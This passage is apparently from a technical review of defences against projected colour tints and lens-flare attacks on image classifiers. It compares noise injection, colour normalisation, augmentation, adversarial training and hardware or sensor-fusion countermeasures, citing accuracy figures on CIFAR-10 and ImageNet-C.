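Some defences add random noise to each incoming picture to disrupt precisely aimed perturbations, without having trained the network on noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested this against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Adding noise raised accuracy on the attacked pictures from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and compression gave similar results when they changed the picture by a similar amount.

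The protection largely disappeared when the attacker expected it. Dziedzic and Krishnan cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network defended with Gaussian noise to 23.8% by adjusting the attack once for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. They could reduce it to zero with more rounds of adjustment. Defences that added noise throughout the network, and also during training, held up better, but an attacker could weaken them by averaging gradients over several draws of the defender's noise.

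Man and colleagues average over random draws in the same way when they fit noise parameters, so fitted per-channel noise already has to work despite random grain. A little more grain from the defender only changes the σ the attacker should have planned for. Adding grain does little against a tint that moves the image well past the decision boundary.

### Removing or ignoring the tint

Colour normalisation removes the mean shift that noise adds to each channel. For each picture, the defender subtracts each channel's average and puts a fixed value in its place. If every green value has risen by 0.1, the average has risen by 0.1 too, so the subtraction removes the tint exactly. In a linear classifier, this makes the slopes within each channel add up to zero, so even an attacker who knows about the defence gains nothing from a uniform tint. The attacker can still use the grain, which is inefficient.

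Many programs already include a step called normalisation, but it leaves the tint in because it applies the same constants to every picture. For their ImageNet networks, for example, Rusak and colleagues subtracted 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values, then divided by three other constants.

Subtracting each picture's own average has several limits:

- **Clipping.** Suppose half of the green values are 0.4 and the other half are 1. A tint of 0.1 turns them into 0.5 and 1, and the average rises by only 0.05. After the subtraction, the values are 0.45 and 0.95, so the darker half is still too green and the brighter half now has too little green.
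- **Blocks.** If a projector adds 0.2 to the green values in the top half of a picture and nothing in the bottom half, the subtraction leaves +0.1 at the top and −0.1 at the bottom. The defence has given the attacker negative light, which no projector can produce.
- **Grain.** The subtraction doesn't change it.
- **Natural colour.** A picture's average colour is useful evidence, for example when a blue background suggests a ship. The classifier loses it and has to be trained on normalised pictures.

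Dividing each channel by its standard deviation as well would undo the uniform dimming caused by automatic exposure, since it reverses any change that multiplies a channel by one number and adds another. Restoring the contrast would also amplify the camera's own noise, by a factor of 2.3 if the object keeps 43% of its brightness.

Ordinary white balance is a weaker remedy because it multiplies values instead of subtracting from them. For example, a green tint of 0.1 raises the green values of three grey areas from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.6 and 1. To restore the average, white balance multiplies green by 5/6, which gives 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. The middle area is grey again, but the dark one remains greenish and the bright one turns slightly magenta. White balance is better suited to coloured room light, which multiplies the colours of a scene, than to light added inside the lens.

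Colour augmentation trains the classifier on randomly tinted copies of images and does not alter the image being classified. A tint has only three dimensions, so random examples can cover the possibilities densely. When an attacker can set every pixel, there are 3,072 dimensions, and random examples almost never come near the worst perturbation. Colour augmentation should therefore work better against tints than noise training does against per-pixel attacks. It can also cover clipped tints and coloured blocks if the training includes them. However, it offers no guarantee, and a network that learns to ignore colour may confuse objects that differ mainly in colour.

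Yang and colleagues report the closest results. Their networks handled rotated hues, but not tints, in simple computer graphics. The certificates for brightness are stronger evidence that a classifier can learn to tolerate large uniform shifts.

### Whether robustness to worst-case perturbations carries over

Adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbations, is the best-established defence against attackers who control every pixel. Researchers disagree about whether it also helps against random noise. Ford and colleagues argue that robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to noise should improve together, since the distance to the nearest error and the error rate under noise both depend on where the decision boundary lies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise each improved both measures, though adversarial training increased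 the distance more and noise training reduced the error rate more.

Rusak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet.

| Network and training | All 15 kinds of damage | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2% | 29.3% | 68.0% | 39.1% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1% | 20.5% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0% | 35.7% | 71.2% | 42.8% | 49.1% |
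| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0% | 35.2% | 58.8% | 9.3% | 4.6% |

*Accuracy on ImageNet-C.*

Part of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's loss on ImageNet-C comes from its lower accuracy on clean pictures. It classified only 60.5% of those correctly, about 15 percentage points fewer than the ordinary network, which is a larger drop than the 10 points it lost on ImageNet-C. But lower clean accuracy can't explain the collapse under fog and reduced contrast. That collapse is worrying for a camera attacked with a projector, because stray light and automatic exposure also add haze and reduce the object's contrast.

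The evidence that training on noise improves robustness to worst-case perturbations is more consistent than the evidence for the reverse. Against very small worst-case perturbations, with an ℓ2 length of 0.12, accuracy was 41.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 50.1% after Adversarial Noise Training and 58.1% after adversarial training.

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were 71% to 76% accurate under Gaussian noise and 65% to 70% accurate when the colour channels were transformed. The comparison includes no ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helped. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) also compares adversarially trained networks only with each other,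 on a version of ImageNet-C made from CIFAR-10 pictures. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies misleading associations in the training data rather than noise. It supports the view that adversarial training can make a network less reliable on unfamiliar data, but finds exceptions when the training perturbations are small.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Ford and colleagues' argument is about grain, but much of the damage in ImageNet-C isn't grain. Even for grain, the benefit seen on CIFAR-10 didn't appear on ImageNet. There is no good reason to expect a benefit for tints, and Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts fooled an adversarially trained network about as easily as an ordinary one.

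More training of the same kind is unlikely to change this. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified defences, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network learned from 300 million generated pictures and reaches 74% accuracy under attack. Presumably the attacks could change each value by up to 8 steps, the usual limit, whereas a green tint of 0.1 changes values by more than 25 steps.

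### Lens hoods, flare detection and other sensors

Defensive distillation, once a promising defence, didn't protect the CIFAR-10 network that Man and colleagues attacked. They left tests of other defences to future work and discussed several ways to protect the camera instead.

A lens hood keeps stray light from reaching the lens and forming ghosts. But it narrows the camera's angle of view, which is unacceptable for many cars and security cameras, and it can't block a projector within that view. Anti-glare coatings weaken ghosts without eliminating them. Liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape, have fewer internal reflections, but few cameras use them. Infrared filters stop attacks that use infrared light but not those that use visible light. None of these measures would help against radio interference, which enters behind the lens.

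Software could look for ghosts in an image and check them for suspicious patterns. Man and colleagues point out that ghosts are hard to find because they are usually transparent, that natural ghosts are so common that false alarms are inevitable, and that an attacker could fit the light to deceive the detector as well as the classifier. A single flat colour should be the hardest case, because without a pattern it looks much like the ghost of an ordinary lamp.

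A system can also rely less on a single camera. A car could check a detected stop sign against a map of known signs, although a map can't show whether a pedestrian is in the road. It could also combine several cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A tint wouldn't affect radar or lidar because they don't depend on the colours in the picture, but they can't read signs. A second camera at a different angle can, and the attacker would have to aim a separate ghost at that camera too.
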